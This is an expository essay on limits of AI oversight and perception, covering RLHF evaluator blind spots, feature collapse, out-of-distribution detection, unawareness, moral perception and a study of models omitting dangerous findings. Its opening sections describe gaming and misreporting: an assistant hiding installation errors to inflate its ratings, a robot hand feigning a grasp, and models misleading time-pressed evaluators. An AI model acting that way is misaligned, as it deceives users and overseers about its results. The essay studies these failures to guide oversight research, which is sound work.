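Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A failure is worth -5 if the user sees the error and -6 if the error is hidden, because a hidden error makes the failure harder to fix. The user sees only a log of successes and any errors the assistant hasn't suppressed. An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failure.

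| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value to a trusting user | Apparent value to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

A trusting user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure, while a suspicious user thinks the chance is 90 per cent. Training on the trusting user's ratings favours hiding errors, even though showing them is better for that user. Training starts to favour showing errors when the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is about 83 per cent.

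Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, and it earns a higher apparent value than that policy. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

Distrust can cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification, where the system gives up some real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging. If the user suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job, training favours long logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

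They prove that if the policy RLHF favours is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF does not also favour. This holds when the same events always produce the same observation.

The proof assumes a simple model of how people choose, and the experiments used simulated evaluators, but similar failures have occurred with people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites work by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

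### Working back from what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what an evaluator believed had happened, they could treat the rating as a judgement of that instead of what actually happened. Approval of the robot hand would then be evidence that people want the ball grasped, and training would no longer reward the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, because people are unlikely to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Let $\epsilon_i$ be how strongly the evaluator believes feature $i$ to be present, $\lambda_i$ how strongly it really is present, and $R_i$ how much the evaluator values it. Then

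$$\text{apparent value} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

Suppose only a grasp matters, the evaluator believes with strength 0.9 that one occurred, and the video's apparent value is 9. A grasp must then be worth 10. If the hand never touched the ball, the true value is 0.

This works only for features that affect the evaluator's beliefs. If the hand scratches the ball where the camera can't show it, and the evaluator never considers that it might, then the scratch's $\epsilon_i$ is zero for every video. The ratings are the same whether the evaluator would hate the scratch or not care about it, so they cannot determine $R_i$.

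A similar ambiguity can arise when an evaluator thinks more than one thing could have happened. The trusting user in the software example rates an empty log at −0.6. If the developers know that this user sees a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and that doing nothing is worth 0, they can work out that a hidden failure is worth −6. If they didn't know the value of doing nothing, many pairs of values for the two outcomes would fit the same rating.

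Lang, Foote and colleagues tried the correction in four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view produced the best policy in three. Their theory guaranteed success in only two, and they attributed the third to luck. They also gave the method the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody would have for a real person. When the ratings determine the true values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

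For real evaluators, Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to build an approximate model of people's beliefs. This model must be able to express every set of values and ratings that the evaluator's own features allow, but it need not reproduce those features exactly. As of 2025, the proposal was preliminary and had not been tested experimentally.

Developers can also give evaluators more information. They could combine many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full record, or let evaluators ask the system what happened. Asking the system helps only if it detected the relevant event and reports it accurately.

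## Whether a system can detect its own blind spots

A system that did not register an event might still be able to report that it had missed something, but there is a short argument that it can't. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation that the system computes from input $x$, and let $g$ be any later computation. Then

$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\phi(x_1)) = g(\phi(x_2))$$

The computation $g$ may produce the system's action, its confidence, its explanation, or its answer when someone asks whether anything is wrong. If two situations have the same representation, $g$ gives the same output for both, or the same probabilities over outputs if chance is involved.

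Suppose a warehouse robot discards the sound of the fire alarm, and an operator keeps asking how sure it is that the building is safe. If the building is unsafe exactly when the alarm is ringing, and the alarm is ringing 5 per cent of the times the operator asks, the robot's best answer is always 95 per cent. That answer is well calibrated, because the building is safe 95 per cent of the times the robot gives it. A test of average calibration would therefore not reveal the blind spot, even though the robot is 95 per cent sure the building is safe whenever the alarm is ringing.

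Under this argument, a system can still know in general that it has a blind spot. A robot trained on its own manual, among other texts, could correctly state that it does not respond to sounds. But it could say this whether or not an alarm was ringing in the warehouse, so the operator cannot learn from the statement whether one is ringing now.

### Where the argument fails to apply

The argument is valid, but its conditions often don't hold in real systems, where two representations are seldom exactly equal. The classifiers trained on merged CIFAR-10 labels seemed to have collapsed, yet their last layer still separated aeroplanes from dogs. A small difference has limited effect on an output that changes slowly with the representation. If a confidence score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between representations, a distance of 0.01 can change it by at most 2 percentage points.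 A separate detector could amplify the same difference, provided that noise doesn't obscure it.

The argument also applies only to outputs computed from $\phi(x)$ alone. If $\phi$ is the last layer of a network, an engineer can attach a detector to an earlier layer, where the two situations may still have different representations, or run a second network alongside the first, as domain filtering does.

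Later observations can expose an error too. The robot that ignored the alarm may find the aisles full of people a minute later. If it predicted empty aisles, it now has evidence that it missed something, but the evidence comes late and doesn't show what it missed.

### High confidence in unfamiliar territory

Engineers often want a system to pass unfamiliar cases to a person. To detect these cases, they can measure how far an input's representation lies from those of the training examples and lower the system's confidence as the distance grows. This method fails when there is feature collapse, which *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes as a model giving a novel input the same representation as a known one.

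Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied it in systems with two parts. A network computes features, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that grows less certain away from its training data, makes predictions from them. The training objective rewards a good fit to the labels, but it also contains a penalty:

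$$\log \big| K + \sigma^2 I \big|$$

$K$ is a table of similarities between the training examples' representations, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise, and the bars denote a determinant. For two examples with similarity $k$, the determinant is $(1 + \sigma^2)^2 - k^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.19 if the representations are completely dissimilar and −1.56 if they are identical. The objective therefore favours moving representations together, as far as fitting the examples' labels allows.

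The penalty applies only to training examples, so it affects unfamiliar inputs only indirectly. In a demonstration with two clusters of points on a plane, the network mapped the whole plane onto a line. A point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them, where a Gaussian process would make a confident prediction for it.

The researchers then tested whether uncertainty could separate familiar photographs (CIFAR-10) from photographs of house numbers. One system labelled 93.6 per cent of the familiar photographs correctly, but its AUC for separating the two kinds was 0.498, no better than chance. A second system of the same general type had an AUC of 0.876.

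Their remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

$$a\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If $a$ is above zero, different inputs can't share a representation. With a network designed to approximate this constraint, the two systems scored 0.959 and 0.958. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues had also changed the kind of network, and the new kind scored 0.932 with an ordinary output layer and no constraint. The constraint may therefore account for only a small part of the improvement. Van Amersfoort and colleagues accept that the resulting uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, partly because some layers reduce the image's resolution, which breaks the lower limit. The lower limit also protects a difference only in proportion to its size in the input, so it may give little protection to an important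 detail that occupies few pixels.

Better uncertainty estimates are still useful. On a medical benchmark, the system predicted how individual infants would respond to a treatment. When it referred the 10 per cent of cases it was least sure about to an expert, the typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred the same share at random.

### Missing familiar features

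Some systems detect new kinds of object even though their networks never learned features for them. A common detector flags an image when a classifier's highest score for any known class is low. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that such detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images of the other four strongly activated about 6. Another experiment tested a classifier for eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes and dogs, on seven other kinds. To find which features responded to an object and not its background, the experimenters blurred the object and recorded which activations changed.

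In the image that the detector rated most unfamiliar, features that normally count towards the chosen class were only weakly active, which lowered the score by 6.2. The other kinds of feature in the analysis lowered it by 1.3 in total. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, the features that normally count towards the chosen class accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's ratings.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the detector's AUC from 0.671 to 0.540. The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the highest score high. For example, a warehouse camera could fail to flag a piece of fallen ceiling next to a parcel. The experiments did not test this second prediction.

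New objects that closely resemble known ones are hard to detect for a similar reason. The classifier tends to mistake them for known categories with high confidence, a problem Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

Training a network on more kinds of object helps it detect unfamiliar ones. When a network learned 80 extra classes alongside its original 10, its AUC for detecting 10 classes it had not been trained on rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The new objects still activated fewer features than the known ones, so the detector probably still relied on the absence of familiar features, but those features were now more specific.

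### Learning from examples or from a teacher

Developers can also train a network on examples of unfamiliar images. In the usual method, called outlier exposure, the network learns to give every class the same probability when it sees one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this moved the features of new unfamiliar images away from the familiar ones, but left them in almost the same few dimensions. They added a loss that pushes unfamiliar images into dimensions the known classes don't use:

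$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \big| z^{\top} w_i \big|$$

In this formula, $z$ is the feature vector of an unfamiliar image, $w_i$ is the output layer's weight vector for class $i$, and $C$ is the number of classes. Both vectors are scaled to length 1. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, the detector missed 29.6 per cent of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones, about 8 percentage points better than outlier exposure. The method needs unfamiliar images for training, and someone has to choose them.

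Teacher-guided training does without such a collection. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, proposed it for classifiers trained on a single domain, the setting in which domain feature collapse occurs. The teacher is a frozen copy of DINOv2. For each training image, the method removes the part of the teacher's representation that separates the classes. The student network then learns to predict what remains as well as the label:

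$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The second term measures the angle between the student's prediction and the teacher's remaining features, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The extra target rewards the student for keeping features that the labels don't require. After training, the developers discard the teacher, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, using the same measure as in their study of domain feature collapse. These are the average false positive rates of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance:

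| Network | False positives, other domains | False positives, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, with teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, ordinary training | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, with teacher | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| Teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The student learned part of the teacher's ability to recognise other domains, but remained far behind the teacher. The gain was small when the student was also a DINOv2 network, probably because it had little new to learn from a copy of its starting point. The paper describes detecting new classes within the same domain as "largely unsolved". The method also reduced the share of correct labels on one dataset, of yoga poses, by 4.1 percentage points.

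The same study found that collapse was incomplete. In networks trained without a teacher, unfamiliar images had more energy than familiar ones in the dimensions that the classes did not use, in 38 of 40 combinations of dataset and training split. As in an earlier study by the same researchers, Mahalanobis distance also did much better on other domains than detectors that relied on class scores. The familiarity hypothesis may therefore be a good description of detectors that use class scores, but not of everything the representation contains. In the CIFAR-10 experiment presented with the hypothesis, the ranking was reversed, with an AUC of 0.883 for the highest class score and 0.597 for Mahalanobis distance, so the better detector depends on the network and the test.

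### Splitting a state when reward requires it

An agent that keeps a record of its experience can sometimes find a distinction it has been missing without a teacher. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) describes a reinforcement learning agent that starts with few internal states and splits one only if the split helps it predict future reward.

Suppose a robot reaches a junction that looks the same whether it came from the north or the south corridor, so both routes lead to one internal state. The robot records the discounted reward that follows each action, separately for each route. McCallum's *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* describes comparing confidence intervals for these rewards. If the interval for turning right is 7 to 9 after the north corridor and 2 to 4 after the south corridor, the two don't overlap,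 so the robot splits the junction state in two and from then on remembers which way it came.

The robot can repair its perception this way because its record still contains a difference that its current state leaves out. Unexplained variation in reward would not be enough, because without a record of the robot's route, returns of 8 on some days and 3 on others would look like chance.

A later version, U-Tree, applies the test to individual sensor readings as well as to memories. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum tried U-Tree on a simulated car that had to weave through trucks on a four-lane highway. The car lost 10 points whenever it scraped a slower truck and 1 point whenever a faster truck behind it honked, and otherwise gained 0.1. The simulation had more than 21,000 states, and the sensors could give more than 2,500 different combinations of readings.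 The agent needed only 143 internal states, and it drove better than a policy that took an expert two hours to write.

One of the sensors reported the colour of the truck ahead. Colour was not part of the reward, so if it also gave no information about a truck's speed or position, the test would provide no reason to keep it. The same would be true of a fire alarm that made no difference to parcel deliveries. More experience would narrow the confidence intervals for "alarm" and "no alarm" around the same value, strengthening the robot's evidence that the distinction was useless. Utile distinction memory therefore can't find a specification gap, because it can find only differences that affect the reward.

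U-Tree may also miss a feature that helps only in combination with another. If reward depends on whether two switches match, for example, neither switch alone predicts reward. U-Tree can test combinations of features, but only up to a size the designer sets. An agent could instead split states to predict its observations, as an earlier method by Chrisman did. That could preserve information about the alarm if the robot had a microphone, but it could fail to separate places that look the same and differ only in reward.

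### Possibilities an agent cannot express

Decision theorists study a similar limit, which they call unawareness. A standard Bayesian agent has a list of possibilities, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. It gives no probability at all to a proposition it can't express in terms of the list.

Being unaware of a proposition differs from giving it a probability of zero. An agent that thinks a fire is impossible can still answer questions about fires and bet against them, but an agent that is unaware of fires can do neither. Ordinary learning can't help either agent, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. A probability of zero stays zero, and a proposition with no probability can't be updated. Inverse reward design has the same weakness if the true reward is not among the candidates.

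How should an agent revise its beliefs when it becomes aware of something new? Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities should stay the same. If $A$ and $B$ are two possibilities the agent already knew about, and $P'$ is its probability after its awareness grows, then

$$\frac{P'(A)}{P'(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose a robot finds an aisle blocked and knows of two explanations. It gives a fallen parcel a probability of 0.6 and a parked forklift 0.4. It then learns that people sometimes fill the aisles during an evacuation. If it gives this explanation 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, the parcel's probability drops to 0.48 and the forklift's to 0.32. If it later rules out an evacuation, Bayes' rule returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. But Bayes' rule does not determine the 0.2, so the robot needs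 another way to choose it.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the relative likelihoods of old ones. To adapt their point to the warehouse, suppose a robot thinks that workers are on strike on 10 per cent of days. Workstations are empty on 90 per cent of strike days and, as far as it knows, on 1 per cent of other days. One morning it finds them empty and concludes that there is a strike with a probability of about 91 per cent:

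$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91$$

The robot then becomes aware of fire drills, which happen on a tenth of the days without a strike and always empty the workstations. The chance of finding them empty on a day without a strike rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent, and the probability of a strike falls to about 48 per cent. Keeping the old ratio of 10 to 1 between "strike" and "no strike" would be a mistake, because that ratio did not account for fire drills.

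An agent can prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I have not thought of". A robot that reserves 10 per cent may have reason to slow down or ask for help. But it can't use the reserve to decide whether to clear the aisle or leave the building, because it has no description of what the surprise might be. The rule for revising beliefs also doesn't explain how an agent comes to think of a new possibility.

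### Teaching a robot a missing feature

A person can supply the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for robot arms that learn from people's physical corrections. Suppose an arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot's reward includes features such as its distance from the table, but nothing about laptops. The robot checks whether any weighting of its existing features would explain the push. If none does, it treats the push as a sign that a feature is missing instead of changing the weights.

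The robot then asks for feature traces. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. A small network learns a function $\psi$ whose value falls along each trace. For an earlier position $s_i$ and a later position $s_j$, training raises the probability

$$P(s_i \succ s_j) = \frac{e^{\psi(s_i)}}{e^{\psi(s_i)} + e^{\psi(s_j)}}$$

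A trace with 20 positions gives 190 such pairs, so a few traces provide many comparisons. After learning the feature, the robot adds it to the reward and uses the person's corrections to work out how much weight to give it.

This is consistent with the argument about identical representations, because the robot's raw input includes the laptop's position and only its list of reward features leaves the laptop out. If the sensors did not register the laptop, two traces that differed only in the laptop's position would give the robot identical input, and no number of demonstrations could teach it the feature.

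The method also requires the person to know which feature is missing and to be able to demonstrate it from strong to weak. The traces must vary enough to rule out other explanations. If the person always lifts the arm straight up from the laptop, the robot could learn height instead of distance from the laptop. Distance is easy to demonstrate with a robot arm, but a bystander's sense of threat is much harder. Because the robot requests traces only after a correction it can't explain, it never requests them for a feature the person has also overlooked.

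## How missing features limit judgement

Judgement here means deciding which features of a case matter and how to respond to them, as opposed to calculating with features that someone has already supplied. A robot arm that has learned to measure its distance from a laptop still has to determine how much the laptop matters, and whether it matters at all when the cup is empty. In the warehouse with 10 hours of work a day, anyone who knows that the owner's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$ can calculate that an even split is best. Deciding to include safety checks in the formula took judgement, because no calculation using deliveries alone would have added them.

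In *Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls this kind of calculation "reckoning" and holds that computers excel at it. He reserves "judgment" for dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation at hand. Writing before today's language models, he argued that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to it.

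*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised. It may be a fair standard for intelligence, but it gives less guidance than Smith suggests about when and how to use AI. The thinner definition above doesn't require commitment, so it leaves open whether a machine could meet Smith's standard. It also lets us test whether a system picks up the relevant feature and whether that feature changes its decisions.

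### Noticing what matters

The idea that good judgement starts with seeing a situation properly owes much to the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. According to *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought*, she identified goodness with the ability to see people and situations undistorted by one's fears, expectations or desires. Mockingbird's *Iris Murdoch and the Freedom of Attention* retells her example of a woman, M, who feels hostile towards her daughter-in-law, D, and thinks her good-hearted but unpolished. By paying careful attention to D over time, M comes to see that qualities she had disapproved of deserve her respect.

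How literally should we take this talk of seeing? Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, discuss a case from the philosopher Laurence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, where a woman is standing with two full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman, but only Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner separate two accounts of what Joan has and John lacks:

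- On the contentful account, Joan's experience represents a moral property, much as it represents colours and shapes.
- On the attentional account, Joan's attention goes to the features that make a moral difference, and this affects her moral judgements. Her experience need not represent anything as moral.

Vance and Werner defend the attentional account, partly because it is less controversial. It is hard to say what wrongness would look like, whereas a wince or a heavy bag is plainly visible. They call such features moral difference-makers, and almost any feature can be one in the right context. The colour red usually makes no moral difference, but it does when a driver runs a red light and hits someone.

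For a machine, the attentional account sets the lower bar. The warehouse robot would not need any representation of wrongness, only representations of the alarm and the people, with enough influence on its decisions. (The attention weights inside a neural network are a different thing, since a high weight does not show that the network treats something as important.)

In *Salience and what matters*, Archer ties noticing more closely to valuing. In one of her examples, you are so taken with a blind date's looks that you don't notice their rudeness to the waiter. She argues that we can fairly criticise you for this because what stands out to you reflects what you take to matter. On her view, failing to notice the rudeness is failing to evaluate it as mattering. A trained system, however, can detect something without treating it as mattering, as with the robot that reports the alarm correctly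 and drives on. Archer's account concerns people, who can reconsider what matters and then notice different things.

### The argument from perception to judgement

The case against relying on the judgement of trained systems can be set out in four steps:

1. Judging a case well requires the features that matter in it.
2. Training secures only the features that its target rewards.
3. Targets omit some features that matter.
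4. So a trained system's judgement fails in cases that turn on those features.

The conclusion that judgement fails is stronger than the premises allow, because a system may still have features that training does not ensure, either left over from pretraining or kept as by-products. That conclusion requires the strong form of the claim about targets, that training encodes nothing beyond what helps the score. The weak form supports only the conclusion that training does not guarantee good judgement in those cases.

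The premise that judgement needs the relevant features also has exceptions, because a system can act well without detecting them. A robot that always keeps the fire exits clear does the right thing during a fire whether or not it hears the alarm. But a fixed rule has a price. Let $p$ be the chance that the alarm is ringing, $H$ the harm from working on through an alarm, and $D$ the loss from stopping when there is no alarm. A robot that can't tell the two situations apart has to follow one policy in both, so its average loss is at least

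$$\min\big(pH,\; (1-p)D\big)$$

A robot that hears the alarm can avoid both losses. Suppose $H$ is 100 and $D$ is 1. If the alarm rings 5 per cent of the time, always working gives an average loss of 5 and never working gives 0.95, so the deaf robot does best by never working. If the alarm rings one time in a thousand, the average losses are 0.1 and 0.999. The deaf robot then does best by always working, which keeps its average loss small but is the wrong decision every time the alarm rings.

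A system can also reach acceptable answers by relying on something that merely accompanies the relevant feature. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction by Haas and colleagues between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. An imitation may be good enough while conditions stay the same. The pneumonia network did well when the hospital an X-ray came from helped predict the disease, but it did worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

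The evidence most directly challenges the premise about training. Networks keep many features that their targets do not require, and a target as broad as predicting text rewards a great deal of moral knowledge even though morality is not part of the target. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 small and medium-sized language models on pairs of short phrases that differed in one standard, such as morality, prudence or etiquette. When a prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", each model favoured the standard chosen by human annotators in 81 to 92 per cent of cases.

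The models encoded this category but made little use of it. Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words from the representations in eight of the models. In seven, this weakened the preference for the morally better option, but only by 2 to 11 per cent. The components that most influenced verdicts about theft influenced verdicts about rude remarks just as much. But the test phrases contained little besides the conduct being judged, so the tests do not show whether the models would pick out the same conduct in a long, cluttered description.

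It is hard to deny that targets omit things that matter, but it does not follow from the premise about training that a system will lack the features to detect those things. A reward based only on the number of parcels delivered leaves out workers' safety, but a delivery robot trained on it would still benefit from detecting workers, because bumping into them slows it down.

Part of the problem remains even when the target requires a feature, because the system may need to represent that feature only in terms that serve the target. The robot has to represent workers as obstacles with a position and a speed, but it need not represent whether they are trying to leave the building. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, Van Grunsven (2026) makes a similar point about courts. Drawing on Murdoch, she argues that judges should keep responding to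 a defendant as a particular person whom no fixed picture can capture. She fears that legal AI, which works with quantifiable data points, will disregard whatever about a person's life does not fit them.

Van Grunsven accepts that human perception can also be biased. She cites a finding that employers won 92 per cent of court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act, which was meant to open workplaces to disabled people. Some lawmakers wanted to remove such bias, so they supported a 1984 American law that replaced much of judges' sentencing discretion with mechanical rules. A feature missing from an AI system is therefore a reason to prefer a human judge only if the human is more likely to notice it and give it proper weight. Her argument is about what codified procedures tend to leave out, and she doesn't measure how often either kind of judge goes wrong.

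### The inattentional gap

People often miss what they aren't looking for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized image of a gorilla, though many of them had looked straight at it. Shin tested whether a narrow request has a similar effect on AI models.

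He combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings to make 64 written radiology scenarios. One of the findings was a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest. He gave each scenario to four models with three different instructions. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one told the model to report the nodule and mention nothing else, and the open one asked for all clinically significant findings. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model reported the dangerous finding:

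| Model | Focused | Strict | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap. For a model $m$ and a scenario $i$, it is

$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model reports the finding and 0 if it does not. He averages it only over scenarios in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction, so that a model's inability to recognise a finding does not count as a gap.

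The models usually did the requested task well, completing the nodule work-up in 91 per cent of the focused trials. In about seven out of ten trials, the two GPT-4o models completed the work-up but left out the dangerous finding. A test that scored only the work-up would have counted these answers as successes. The gap was smaller in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

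In a second study, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to the lung area of 12 chest images, on the left or the right, making 48 pictures. He asked the same four models either to count the pairs of ribs carefully or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected. When counting ribs, the two GPT-4o models never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku mentioned it 50 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 54 per cent. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79 to 96 per cent of pictures.

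Some of those open reports could have been guesses, since the instruction hinted that something might be there. Shin checked this with images that contained no added object. When he asked openly, GPT-4o reported one 36 per cent of the time, and the Claude models did so up to 18 per cent of the time. Every model still did better than guessing after he allowed for these false alarms. He later found that the 12 images included two duplicates and two that were not X-rays, but leaving these out did not change the direction of any comparison.

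Answer length seems to matter. In a further test with 24 scenarios, adding a single question about the nodule to a neutral request cut reports of the dangerous finding from 100 per cent to almost none. These answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open analysis. As Shin added more questions and the answers grew longer, Claude Haiku's reporting rate recovered to 88 per cent, but the GPT-4o models stayed at zero. A short answer leaves less room for extra findings, but this can't explain why the GPT-4o models left them out of longer answers.

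### A model that reported the finding anyway, and an outside critic

Shin also ran 24 of the radiology scenarios on three larger models. GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under the focused or strict instruction, although empty responses left only 9 focused and 21 strict comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0 to 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent of the three, reported it in 83 to 96 per cent, including 96 per cent when told not to report any other finding and that doing so would count as a failure.

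A narrow request therefore doesn't have to limit what a model reports. Shin suggests that developers may weight following instructions and reporting dangers differently during training. If so, a training target contributes to the gap after all, by determining how a model responds when a user's request conflicts with a patient's safety. The study can't test this because the companies have not published how they trained these models.

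A second model can catch what the first leaves out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 GPT-4o mini's reports on the 24 scenarios, along with the original scan descriptions, and asked it to flag any critical finding the reports omitted. GPT-4o mini had reported none of the dangerous findings, and Claude flagged all of them. On 24 matched scenarios without a dangerous finding, Claude raised three false alerts. One disagreed with the classification of the nodule, and two flagged missing statements that something was normal or stable.

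The critic could do this only because it had the original description as well as the report. The test was also easy, since each description was a short text with one serious problem besides the nodule. In a hospital, a second model would have to find such problems in real scans, and even the false-alert rate in Shin's test, about one in eight, could cause a lot of unnecessary checking.

### Whether the models merely followed instructions

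Shin argues that instructions narrow the focus of both models and people. Observers miss the gorilla because an experimenter has told them to count or search for something else. In his view, the objection that the models did as they were told therefore doesn't offer a competing explanation.

This answer works better for some of his tests than for others. The strict instruction told the models to mention nothing but the nodule, so their silence shows that they obeyed and is little evidence about what they noticed. Someone who asks for a count of ribs has no obvious need to hear about a yellow star. But a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning other findings. A doctor who made that request would want to know that the patient also had a life-threatening collapsed lung, and a competent colleague would say so. Leaving it out follows the wording of the request but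 misses what the situation calls for, which is a failure of judgement in the sense used here.

The comparison with human blindness is less secure. People who miss the gorilla typically do not know that it was there. Shin measured only what the models wrote, so the study shows that they left the finding out of their narrow reports, but not whether their internal representations still contained it. The open condition shows that each model could encode and report the finding from the same description. The prompt was the immediate cause of the narrowing, since the trained network was the same in all conditions. The results are therefore no evidence that an optimisation target had removed dangerous findings from the models' perception.

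Shin worked alone and used two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to score the answers. Both were also among the models under test. They agreed closely, and the main results did not change when only GPT-4o mini scored Haiku's answers. Shin spot-checked their decisions, but no radiologist did, and two similar judges can make the same mistake. Still, it is fairly easy to check whether a report mentions a collapsed lung, and judging errors are unlikely to explain a difference between 8 and 100 per cent.

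How far the results apply elsewhere is less certain. Shin composed the 64 scenarios from templates, and they contain only eight different dangerous findings. A pilot with real chest X-rays produced some similar omissions, but the judges disagreed too often for the pilot to measure how common these omissions were. The models also differed widely, so newer ones may not behave like GPT-4o.

### The dispute over moral sensitivity

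Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them. It is harder to test than the ability to spot a dangerous finding in a scan, because any doctor would recognise that finding as important, while people may disagree about which features are morally relevant. Many tests also make those features easier for the model to pick out. The writer of a typical dilemma keeps the details that matter, uses loaded words such as "steal", and ends by asking the model to make a choice.

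Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with people who were not philosophers. Their first experiment used 12 dilemmas from earlier research. The second used 12 unfamiliar stories without the loaded language, in which relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones. Almost 600 raters in each experiment read pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally important features. The researchers turned these choices into a score $\beta$ for each source of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model:

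$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Scores are relative to the human answers, which are set at zero. With the published dilemmas, four of the six models scored significantly higher than the human answers. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. With the new stories, no model did better than the human answers and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 (raters would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time), Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21 (45 per cent) and DeepSeek V3 −0.14 (47 per cent). None of the six was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, so the weakness was mainly in noticing and weighing features.

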